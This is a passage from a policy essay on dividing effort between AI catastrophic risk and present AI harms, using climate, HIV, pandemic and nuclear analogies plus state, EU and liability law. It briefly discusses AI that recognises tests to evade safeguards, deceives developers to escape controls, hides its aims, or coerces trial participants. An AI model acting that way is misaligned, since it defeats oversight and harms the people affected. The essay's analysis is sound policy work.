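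The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because when those countries collapsed, others could still trade with them or send aid, which nobody could do if the whole world economy collapsed. Weitzman had also anticipated the point about limits. A limit removes the infinity, but the result may still be very large and depend on where we set the limit. Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

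Nordhaus's most useful objection for anyone with a budget is that the theorem doesn't account for what policies can do. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, the risk from them should not affect how much we spend on deflecting asteroids, however large the expected loss. The foundation's trustees have the same problem when they try to infer the value of their grant from the size of the danger from AI.

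Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the theorem holds. He thought other dangers also deserved attention, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement". AI resembles Weitzman's version of climate change because past experience is little guide to the extremes. But the theorem does not apply for someone who counts only people alive today, because the loss from extinction is then limited to about eight billion lives, a limit that has no obvious equivalent for a longtermist.

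Climate scientists also have physical models on which they largely agree, and ice cores to test them against. They disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, but few doubt that it will cause some. Researchers on AI risk have no such agreed theory, and no similar record to test one against.

### Cutting emissions, adapting and paying for losses

Climate funding has three main uses. Mitigation cuts emissions, which reduces future harm and the chance of extreme warming. Adaptation, such as building sea walls, protects people from changes already under way. "Loss and damage" funding helps people recover from harm that mitigation and adaptation did not prevent.

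Rich countries provided or mobilised $136.7 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2024, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Down To Earth gives the division:

| Use | Amount in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | $86.9 billion | 64% |
| Adaptation | $34.7 billion | 25% |
| Both | $15.1 billion | 11% |

The share for adaptation rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell back to about a quarter, according to the OECD.

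The division is far more lopsided if we include domestic spending by countries, companies and households. Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, counted $1,907 billion for cutting emissions and $64 billion for adaptation in 2024. This thirtyfold gap doesn't measure how much more people care about preventing future warming, because some of the spending had other motives. Households alone invested about $332 billion in things like electric cars and heat pumps, which they also bought for their own use. Investors also have a financial reason to build solar farms that they usually lack for sea walls.

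Poor countries need $305 billion a year for climate adaptation but received only $28.2 billion in public money from rich countries in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme (Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*). Records for 2020 to 2025 show that floods and landslides affected 765 million people, 99% of them in poor and middle-income countries (Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need*, 2026). Pledges to the UN-backed Adaptation Fund reached only $50.2 million at the November 2026 climate summit, about a sixth of its yearly target (Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*).

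Victims of harm that has already happened have received the least. Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD). AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that by November 2026 rich countries had pledged the fund $822 million, about 0.6% of their climate finance for 2024 alone, and it had paid out nothing. In its first round, 119 countries together asked for about $2.8 billion. FRLD (2026) announced that the fund's board had raised the amount available from $250 million to $342 million but put off its decisions until December. The board did set aside $20 million for Nepal after deadly floods in August, but only under pressure from developing countries and after a special meeting.

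The fund is new, and its board says it needs time to assess the requests. Even so, good evidence of a present harm has not been enough to get its victims paid. People harmed by AI may find it easier to identify who is responsible. A family that loses its house in a flood cannot trace the water to a particular country's emissions, while the Dutch parents knew which office had taken their money.

Climate and AI also differ in who profits from reducing the risk. A company that makes solar panels earns more as the world cuts its emissions. AI companies can profit from making their products more reliable, but those that know the most about catastrophic risk earn their money from the systems that may cause it.

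### HIV treatment or prevention

In the 2000s, donors had to decide how much to spend on treating Africans who already had HIV and how much on preventing new infections. In 2002 Elliot Marseille and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* that money spent on prevention would add at least 28 times as many years of life as the same money spent on antiretroviral drugs. The UN's AIDS programme warned in 2009 that five people were becoming infected for every two who started treatment.

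Brock and Wikler argued that year that prevention should come first because it would save more lives. According to Żuradzki, Frick accepted that prevention might save more but thought putting it first would be unfair to people who were already ill. At a ratio of 28 to 1, it would be hard to justify choosing treatment on these grounds, since even the square-root formula that favoured the trapped miner gave him only about twice the weight of other people.

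The United States nevertheless favoured treatment. The 2003 law authorising its global HIV programme directed 55% of the money to treating patients and recommended 20% for prevention.

Later events made that choice look much better. The drugs had cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, but by 2017 poor countries could buy a standard combination for about $75. In 2011 a trial of 1,763 couples in which one partner had HIV found that early treatment cut transmission to the other partner by 96%. Treatment was now known to prevent infections too, and the old ratio no longer applied.

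This does not prove that Brock and Wikler were wrong in 2009, because donors had to decide before they had the results. Other such conflicts may not end so well. But the 28-to-1 ratio depended on drug prices and on what doctors knew about transmission, and both changed within ten years. Estimates of what AI research can achieve are much less certain, so trustees should expect to revise them too.

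The HIV dispute resembles the AI one because it involved a choice between helping known patients and protecting people who could not yet be identified. But HIV researchers could count new infections and run trials of prevention within a few years, whereas no trial can measure how many extinctions a research programme prevents.

### Pandemics and everyday diseases

Before Covid-19, donors spent little on preparing poor countries for a pandemic. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that they spent $374 million in 2019, less than 1% of all foreign aid for health. HIV programmes received more than 20 times as much.

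Donors had good reasons to spend heavily on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which together were killing about 2.5 million people a year. But the World Health Organization later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, equal to about six years of deaths from the three diseases. The pandemic also made those diseases harder to treat. New tuberculosis diagnoses fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, mainly because clinics were closed or overstretched, and deaths from the disease rose.

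Even then, most of the new money went to the emergency. Over those two years, donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to Covid-19 and $1.8 billion to prepare for later pandemics. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The World Bank's new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first year or so.

The United States had already let such a budget shrink. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, it greatly increased its emergency grants to state and local health departments. The main grant fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, a cut of about half after inflation. It rose again after Covid-19 arrived, too late to help with the first wave.

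Funding for everyday diseases is not secure either. Foreign aid for health fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025, partly because Covid-19 spending ended and partly because the United States and other donors made deep cuts. Cutting preparedness therefore does not guarantee that the money will go to people who are already ill.

Funding for AI safety could shrink in the same way if several years pass without a disaster, even if the danger is growing. The lack of a disaster might also mean that the danger was never large, and we can't tell which is true from the level of funding. Health officials can answer that doubt by citing the four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009, but AI safety researchers have no comparable record of past disasters.

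### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Engineers could not wait for enough nuclear accidents to learn how often reactors fail. In the 1970s they began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which works out the chance of a rare accident from the chances of more common failures. With invented figures for one possible accident:

- A large pipe breaks: 1 in 1,000 per year.
- The emergency cooling then fails: 1 in 100.
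- The backup cooling fails too: 1 in 100.
- Chance of a meltdown by this route: 1 in 10 million per year.

Analysts repeat this for every route they can think of and add up the results. They then estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would kill.

The method goes wrong if analysts miss a route, or if one event can disable several safeguards. If whatever stops the emergency cooling always stops the backup too, the chance of a meltdown rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

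The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 that compare a plant's risk with the risks people already run:

- **Early deaths:** for an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- **Cancer:** for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

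An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a plant to add about 5 in 10 million. These are goals for the regulator, and a plant does not automatically break the law by missing them.

Experience provides a rough check on the calculations. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the Commission's supporting goal of one per 10,000 for serious damage to a reactor's core. Five cases from different designs and countries are a small sample, but they are enough to show that an estimate of one per million reactor-years would have been far too low for the world as a whole.

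The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each person, 100 times the nuclear goal for early deaths. The same standard for AI would therefore require a much lower risk than even this fairly sceptical group expects. But the superforecasters' figure is a judgement, while the Commission can examine pumps, valves and generators whose failure rates engineers have measured.

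An AI company could try to calculate its risks the same way, by estimating how often a system attempts something harmful, how often monitoring misses it, and how often containment fails. But a system that can recognise a test might get past several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the system look far safer than it is.

### Deaths from avoiding nuclear power

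After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and it closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha modelled how its power stations would have run without the closures. In their 2022 paper, they estimated that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. A widely quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from their 2019 draft, in which they estimated a higher total cost of about $12 billion a year.

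Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut back fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi reported in 2021 that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel raised electricity prices in Japan, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in very cold weather.

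The response to the accident was also deadly. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among elderly people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the plant.

Nobody can identify the people who died because Germany burned more coal, so the death toll is estimated from models of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. The estimates could be too high or too low, but the models rest on decades of research into how air pollution affects health. We don't need an exact number to conclude that avoiding a dreaded disaster can increase deaths from ordinary causes, and that a government will miss those deaths if it considers only the disaster.

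Germany's reactor closures are a warning for anyone who wants to withdraw useful AI systems for safety's sake. If medical software is already saving patients, switching it off would do harm, much as closing a reactor did. A pause in developing more advanced systems is harder to judge, because nobody knows what those systems would have done, whereas Germany's reactors were producing a known amount of electricity.

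The disasters also differ greatly in size. In 2005 WHO and other UN bodies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Other estimates are several times higher, but no reactor accident could kill everyone. Accepting a thousand ordinary deaths a year may be justified to remove a small chance of extinction, even if it isn't justified to avoid a similar chance of another Chernobyl.

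### People harmed by weapons tests

In nuclear policy, the attempt to prevent a catastrophe itself injured people. The United States exploded bombs in the open air between 1945 and 1962, largely to build an arsenal that would deter a Soviet attack. Radioactive dust fell on communities downwind, and thousands of miners, many of them Navajo, breathed radioactive gas while digging uranium. Officials often told these people that they were safe.

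Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The law offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site, $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests, and $100,000 to uranium miners. By the time the law expired in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims worth over $2.6 billion.

Congress revived the scheme in July 2025 in a tax and spending law. It raised the payment to $100,000 for people who were downwind of tests or took part in them. It also extended the scheme to New Mexico, where the first test took place, and to parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska affected by nuclear waste or a later test. People have until the end of 2027 to apply.

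Claimants have to show only that they lived or worked in a listed place at the right time and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which would usually be impossible. A similar rule could help patients whom a biased health-care algorithm passed over. But Congress was able to draw up its list because scientists knew that radiation causes certain cancers. Nobody has measured the effects of a biased algorithm nearly as well, so a list for AI would be much harder to write.

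The tests were also a government programme meant to protect the whole country, which is a good reason for taxpayers to compensate the victims. When a private company profits from an AI system, the case for making the company pay is stronger. Whoever pays, compensation can come too late to help the victims. Congress did not include New Mexico until 80 years after the first test, when nearly all the adults who had lived near it were dead.

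## Which AI policies reduce both kinds of harm, and which trade one for the other?

Compensation for the victims of nuclear tests came decades late. Legislators can act earlier on AI, and one rule might protect both a family facing a false accusation and everyone who could die in a catastrophe. Whether it does depends largely on its wording. Four questions help to judge any policy:

1. Which systems does it cover?
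2. What harm triggers it?
3. Which scarce resource does it use, such as inspectors or a legislature's time?
4. What side effects does it have?

A policy can address one kind of harm without making the other worse. Suppose a law makes developers test whether their largest models could help someone build a biological weapon. It wouldn't cover a small program that sorts job applications, and a test for weapons knowledge wouldn't detect hiring bias anyway. The law would worsen hiring discrimination only if it took inspectors away from discrimination cases or overrode another law that protects applicants.

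### Frontier laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its independent audits, the first that any state has required, don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

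SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. New York's definition is almost the same, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

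A threshold of fifty victims is low compared with the million deaths in the Delphi study, but none of the best-documented present harms would meet the law's definition. The Dutch tax office's risk model was far too small to qualify, and it harmed families over several years. Face-recognition software leads to wrongful arrests one at a time. Grok may be large enough, but its users asked for the sexual images, and the law counts only deaths, serious injuries and damage to property.

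A state can pass a frontier AI law and still be willing to deal with present harms. New York already required AI companion apps to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, and in October 2026 its governor signed another law to protect children from manipulative chatbots.

Colorado weakened its protections against present AI harms without adding any against catastrophe. Its 2024 law covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, whatever the size of the system. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

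### Europe's two tracks

The European Union put both kinds of rule into one law, the AI Act, but on separate tracks.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models with many uses, with extra duties for the most advanced | AI of any size used in areas such as hiring, public benefits, policing and medical devices |
| Harm | Large-scale harm, including weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Harm to people's health, safety or rights |
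| Main enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | National authorities |
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Most duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were also due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them because many of the technical standards were unfinished, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A benefits agency that installs a faulty system today therefore has 16 months longer before those duties apply. It also doesn't have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights until December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

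There is no sign that the EU delayed one track for the sake of the other, although the dates make it look like a trade. The Omnibus also helps some victims of present harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines since August.

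Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk could compete for the same staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office first used those powers in late August, when it asked some developers about safety and security and more than 30 others about the material they had used to train their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for AI built into very large online platforms, so officials examining a platform's image generator would have less time to check whether a model might escape control.

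Loi, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that protecting human rights could also reduce catastrophic risk, because rights violations may weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against a common danger. This is plausible, but they accept that it needs more research, and nobody has measured how much a rights assessment at a benefits agency would reduce catastrophic risk.

### What an audit has to look for

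Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits partly because audits have already found bias in face recognition and might also catch an AI system subverting human control. Audits can help with both problems, but the same audit won't find both.

In Illinois, an auditor checks each year whether an AI developer has followed the law and its own safety plan. The auditor must see unredacted documents and have no financial interest in the developer. But the safety plan deals only with catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model led to Black patients getting less care.

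To cover both kinds of harm, the law would have to add discrimination and other present harms to the plan and say how to test for them. It would also have to apply to the developer's customers, because a developer doesn't know which applicants an employer rejected. One audit could examine the model and separate audits could examine each important use, under the same rules on auditor independence and access to documents.

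The technology trade group TechNet objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state House, replied that specialist companies and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet has a point, because an auditor can compare a hiring tool's error rates for men and women but has no agreed measure of whether a model will evade control. The lack of an agreed measure is a reason to publish the auditor's methods and reasoning, which Illinois requires, subject to redactions.

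### What people have to report

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. In Illinois, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

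In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could argue that SB 315 would not have required a report. The law may therefore miss some of the best warnings of the disasters it is meant to prevent.

An incident-reporting rule that addressed both kinds of harm would cover near misses and small harms that add up. If 50 injuries in one incident are serious enough to report, so are 50 wrongful arrests involving one piece of software over a year. The report should also state how often the system ran, so that officials can calculate a rate.

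The victims of present harms are often the first to notice them. Illinois lets members of the public report critical incidents but requires officials to review only developers' reports. As introduced, another bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have set up one reporting channel for both frontier models and chatbots that endanger children.

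It is harder to decide who should see incident reports. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, which makes sense if a report explains how to steal a model. But a man jailed after a false match needs the report about his case, so a joint system should let victims see the parts that concern them.

### Who may speak up

SB 315 protects employees from retaliation if they disclose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who reports that a model can help make nerve gas is protected, but an engineer who reports that it underestimates how ill Black patients are would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

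The EU's approach is broader. Its new whistleblower tool accepts reports of any suspected breach of the AI Act, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026). To reduce both kinds of harm, whistleblower protection would have to include contractors and the employees of organisations that use AI, such as a benefits official who sees the same kind of family accused every week. It would also have to cover reports of serious dangers that break no law, since AI law is still incomplete.

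### Suing over a near miss

Under SB 315, Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Lawsuits can cost a company far more and, unlike fines, they compensate the victims. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place.

Liability law can also leave out present harms. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make the producers of software, including AI, liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not discrimination or loss of privacy alone.

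Ordinary damages do little to deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill. The developer can compensate these patients. But a system that would do this might have done something much worse, and Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages for that risk too.

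With invented figures for one company:

- Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, of which the company could pay $1 trillion.
- Expected harm it would never pay for: 1/1,000 × $9 trillion = $9 billion a year.
- The same fault causes about ten smaller accidents a year, each costing $1 million.
- Punitive damages for each accident: $9 billion ÷ 10 = $900 million.

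The company now has a reason to spend up to $9 billion more a year on fixing the fault. The patients also benefit, because lawyers will want to take their cases. But Weil's damages apply only where fixing the cause of the small harm would also lower the catastrophic risk, so a company whose hiring tool discriminated would usually pay only ordinary damages.

American courts would probably resist awards of this size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the ratio here is 900 to 1. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of the disaster Weil describes would fall into that group. Supporters can reply that the Court has sometimes allowed juries to consider harm that could have happened. Most states also require malice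 or recklessness for punitive damages, though legislatures could change that rule.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If a jury believed an expert whose estimate was eight times as high, the award would be $7.2 billion. If AI caused no smaller accidents before a catastrophe, perhaps because a capable system hid its aims, nobody would have a case to bring. Large awards would tempt companies to conceal near misses, so the proposal needs strict reporting rules.

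Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, since a start-up with no assets has little to lose from a lawsuit. This would help present victims too, if the policy covered lost income and discrimination as well as injury. An insurer might refuse to cover a company with poor safety practices. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and some insurers want to avoid AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

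### Should small systems escape?

Size thresholds keep regulators' work manageable. If New York's new AI office had to inspect every employer with a hiring tool, it would have little time for the few companies that could cause a catastrophe. But harm to a particular person doesn't depend on how much computing power went into the system. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier frontier bill in 2024, he complained that it ignored small models and whether a system made important decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a size threshold.

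Such a threshold leaves present victims no worse off if a second law covers AI by its use, as the EU plans. They are worse off if legislators think their work on AI is finished, or if the frontier law stops others from acting. Illinois's SB 315 limits others in a small way, by forbidding cities to regulate frontier models themselves.

The threshold may also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Better training methods could give a smaller model the same dangerous abilities, and a well-funded lab with no sales would escape the heaviest duties.

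### Open models and identity checks

Limits on open models, which anyone can download and change, could reduce both kinds of harm. Developers cannot recall an open model after release, and users can remove its safeguards to get help with a virus or to make sexual images of a classmate. But outsiders can also examine an open model for bias, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. If only a few companies are allowed to control advanced AI, the risk that someone uses it to seize power could also rise. A narrower rule would require tests for specific dangers before release and leave most open models alone.

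Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and monitoring might reveal someone planning an attack, but both burden everyone else. Suppose a company monitors 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its software flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of the innocent users. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police treated every flag as evidence of guilt, they would repeat the Dutch scandal on a larger scale.

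That doesn't rule out all monitoring, since stopping a single engineered virus could save millions of lives. It is a reason to limit identity checks to the most dangerous functions, have a person review each flag, and give users a way to appeal. The same safeguards would have helped the Dutch families.

### Who pays for a delay?

A pause in frontier development would give safety researchers more time, and regulators could use it to deal with the systems already in use. But if it delayed by a year a medicine that would save 100,000 lives annually, about 100,000 people would die as a result. With 8 billion people in the world, the pause would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 80,000. That is a small reduction for anyone who accepts Ord's estimate, but a pause that only delayed the danger by a year would not achieve it.

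A pause limited to training more powerful models would not withdraw harmful systems already deployed, so an agency could keep using an old model to accuse families throughout the pause.

### A national rule in exchange for state laws

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would face audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

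This was a real trade, though narrower than some opponents suggested. States would have kept their laws on civil rights, privacy and the use of AI. California would have lost its requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) notes that the draft itself did not address algorithmic discrimination or deepfakes.

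The argument for a single national rule is partly financial. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A better argument is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state, and most Americans live in states without a law on frontier AI.

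The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would block additional state duties for AI developers only if they concern risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The bill's reach depends largely on who counts as a developer. If courts decide that a company adapting a frontier model to sort patients is a developer, a state might be unable to require a bias audit of the company's software.

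According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but as of 1 December nothing had passed. Her version is much better for present victims, but it assumes that state and federal laws can be ranked by strength. A state law on biased hiring is neither stronger nor weaker than a federal law on biological weapons, so the bill should say that it leaves such state laws in place.

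SB 315 avoids duplicate rules in another way. A developer can comply with the bill's frontier requirements by meeting a federal standard that Illinois officials have judged at least substantially equivalent. Companies could then follow one set of rules on catastrophic risk without any state having to give up its protection against present harms.

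## How can effort be divided when moral theories disagree?

Legislators voting on a pause or a national AI law are unlikely to be certain of any one moral theory, and neither are the foundation's trustees. A trustee might find expected value convincing but suspect that the contractualists are right about the accused families. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government that knows exactly how much a carbon tax would cost people alive now and how much it would help people in the future. The government still can't decide whether to pass the tax because it doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other, and learning more about the tax wouldn't resolve that.

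The simplest method is to follow the theory you find most plausible. But *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) points out that the result can then depend on how we count theories. Suppose a trustee is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, split equally among ten versions, and gives the other 10% to egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. She would then follow egoism, because she gives it 10% and each version of utilitarianism only 9%. She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible, but this ignores how much is at stake. A 51% chance that funding research is slightly better would outweigh a 49% chance that it is a terrible mistake.

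### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a particular moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default method. To apply it, we multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory (how likely we think it is to be right), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

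Suppose the trustees use this method to divide their $5 million between research on catastrophic risk and the families. Assume returns are logarithmic, so doubling the money spent on either use always adds the same amount of good. An extra dollar for either use is then worth that use's weight divided by the amount already spent on it. The best split makes this figure equal for both uses, so each use's share of the money matches its share of the weight. For example, weights of 3 for research and 1 for the families give $3.75 million to research and $1.25 million to the families.

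The trustees think two theories are equally likely to be right:

- **Theory A:** research has a weight of 1,000 and the families have a weight of 1.
- **Theory B:** research has a weight of 0 and the families have a weight of 1.
- **Average:** 500 for research and 1 for the families.

Research gets 99.8% of the money (500/501), and the families get about $10,000. Even if the trustees had only 1% credence in theory A, research would get 91%. This is another form of fanaticism, in which an unlikely moral theory dominates the decision rather than an unlikely outcome.

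Now suppose that, before averaging, the trustees scale each theory's weights to add up to 1, so that neither theory has more influence just because its numbers are larger. Theory A's weights become 0.999 and 0.001, and theory B's stay at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.4995 and 0.5005, so the families and the research each get almost exactly half.

Nothing in either theory tells us which calculation is right. Each theory compares research with helping the families, but neither tells us how much a point on theory A's scale is worth on theory B's. The first calculation assumed that helping the families is worth 1 point under both. That may seem natural, but the same kind of assumption can reverse the result. Suppose theory B gives research some weight, but gives the families 1,000 times as much:

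- **If helping the families is worth 1 point under both theories:** research averages 500 and the families 1, so research gets 99.8%.
- **If research is worth 1 point under both theories:** research averages 1 and the families 500, so the families get 99.8%.

The funder Open Philanthropy found the same problem when it compared helping people with helping chickens. When it measured value in human lives, even a modest credence that chickens matter meant that most of the money should go to chickens, but when it measured value in chicken lives, a modest credence that only humans matter meant that most should go to humans.

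Giving every theory equal weight avoids choosing a unit, but it hides any real difference in how much is at stake under each theory. Some philosophers would instead rescale each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the available options. The result can then change when we add an option that nobody would choose. If the new option scores extremely badly under one theory, rescaling shrinks the differences between that theory's other scores, and the theory has less influence over the choice between research and the families.

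### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched a method in which you imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. This method doesn't compare the theories' scores, and it is less open to fanaticism because a theory doesn't get more delegates when it implies that more is at stake.

Bostrom called the parliamentary model "a bit under-determined", and Newberry and Ord later proposed a voting rule for it. Under a simple majority, a theory with 60 of 100 delegates would win every vote. Newberry and Ord suggest instead giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain.

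Suppose 60 delegates want all $5 million to go to research and 40 want it all to go to the families. Each group cares only about its own cause and values an outcome at the square root of the share its cause receives, so each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

| | Value to the 60 delegates | Value to the 40 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery: 60% chance of all research, 40% of all families | 0.60 | 0.40 |
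| Agreed split: 60% research, 40% families | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 | √0.4 ≈ 0.63 |

Both groups prefer the split, so they all vote for it. If they failed to agree, the trustees might not want to let a lottery choose the less popular option. Newberry and Ord solve this by having the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then picking the option with the most votes.

But the delegates could have agreed on other splits. Any split that gives research between 36% and 84% is better for both groups than the lottery, and the voting rule doesn't determine which one they will choose. Newberry and Ord admit that a full set of rules might be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government.

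The parliament can also go round in circles. Suppose three equally plausible theories rank research, the families and malaria nets as follows:

- **First theory:** research, families, nets.
- **Second theory:** families, nets, research.
- **Third theory:** nets, research, families.

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer research to the families, two-thirds prefer the families to nets, and two-thirds prefer nets to research. If the trustees consider only two options at a time, their choice depends on which two they consider.

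Deciding one grant at a time also stops delegates from conceding a vote they care little about in return for winning one they care about more. They could trade freely if the parliament settled every decision of the trustees' lives at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord think a problem of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

### Buckets of money

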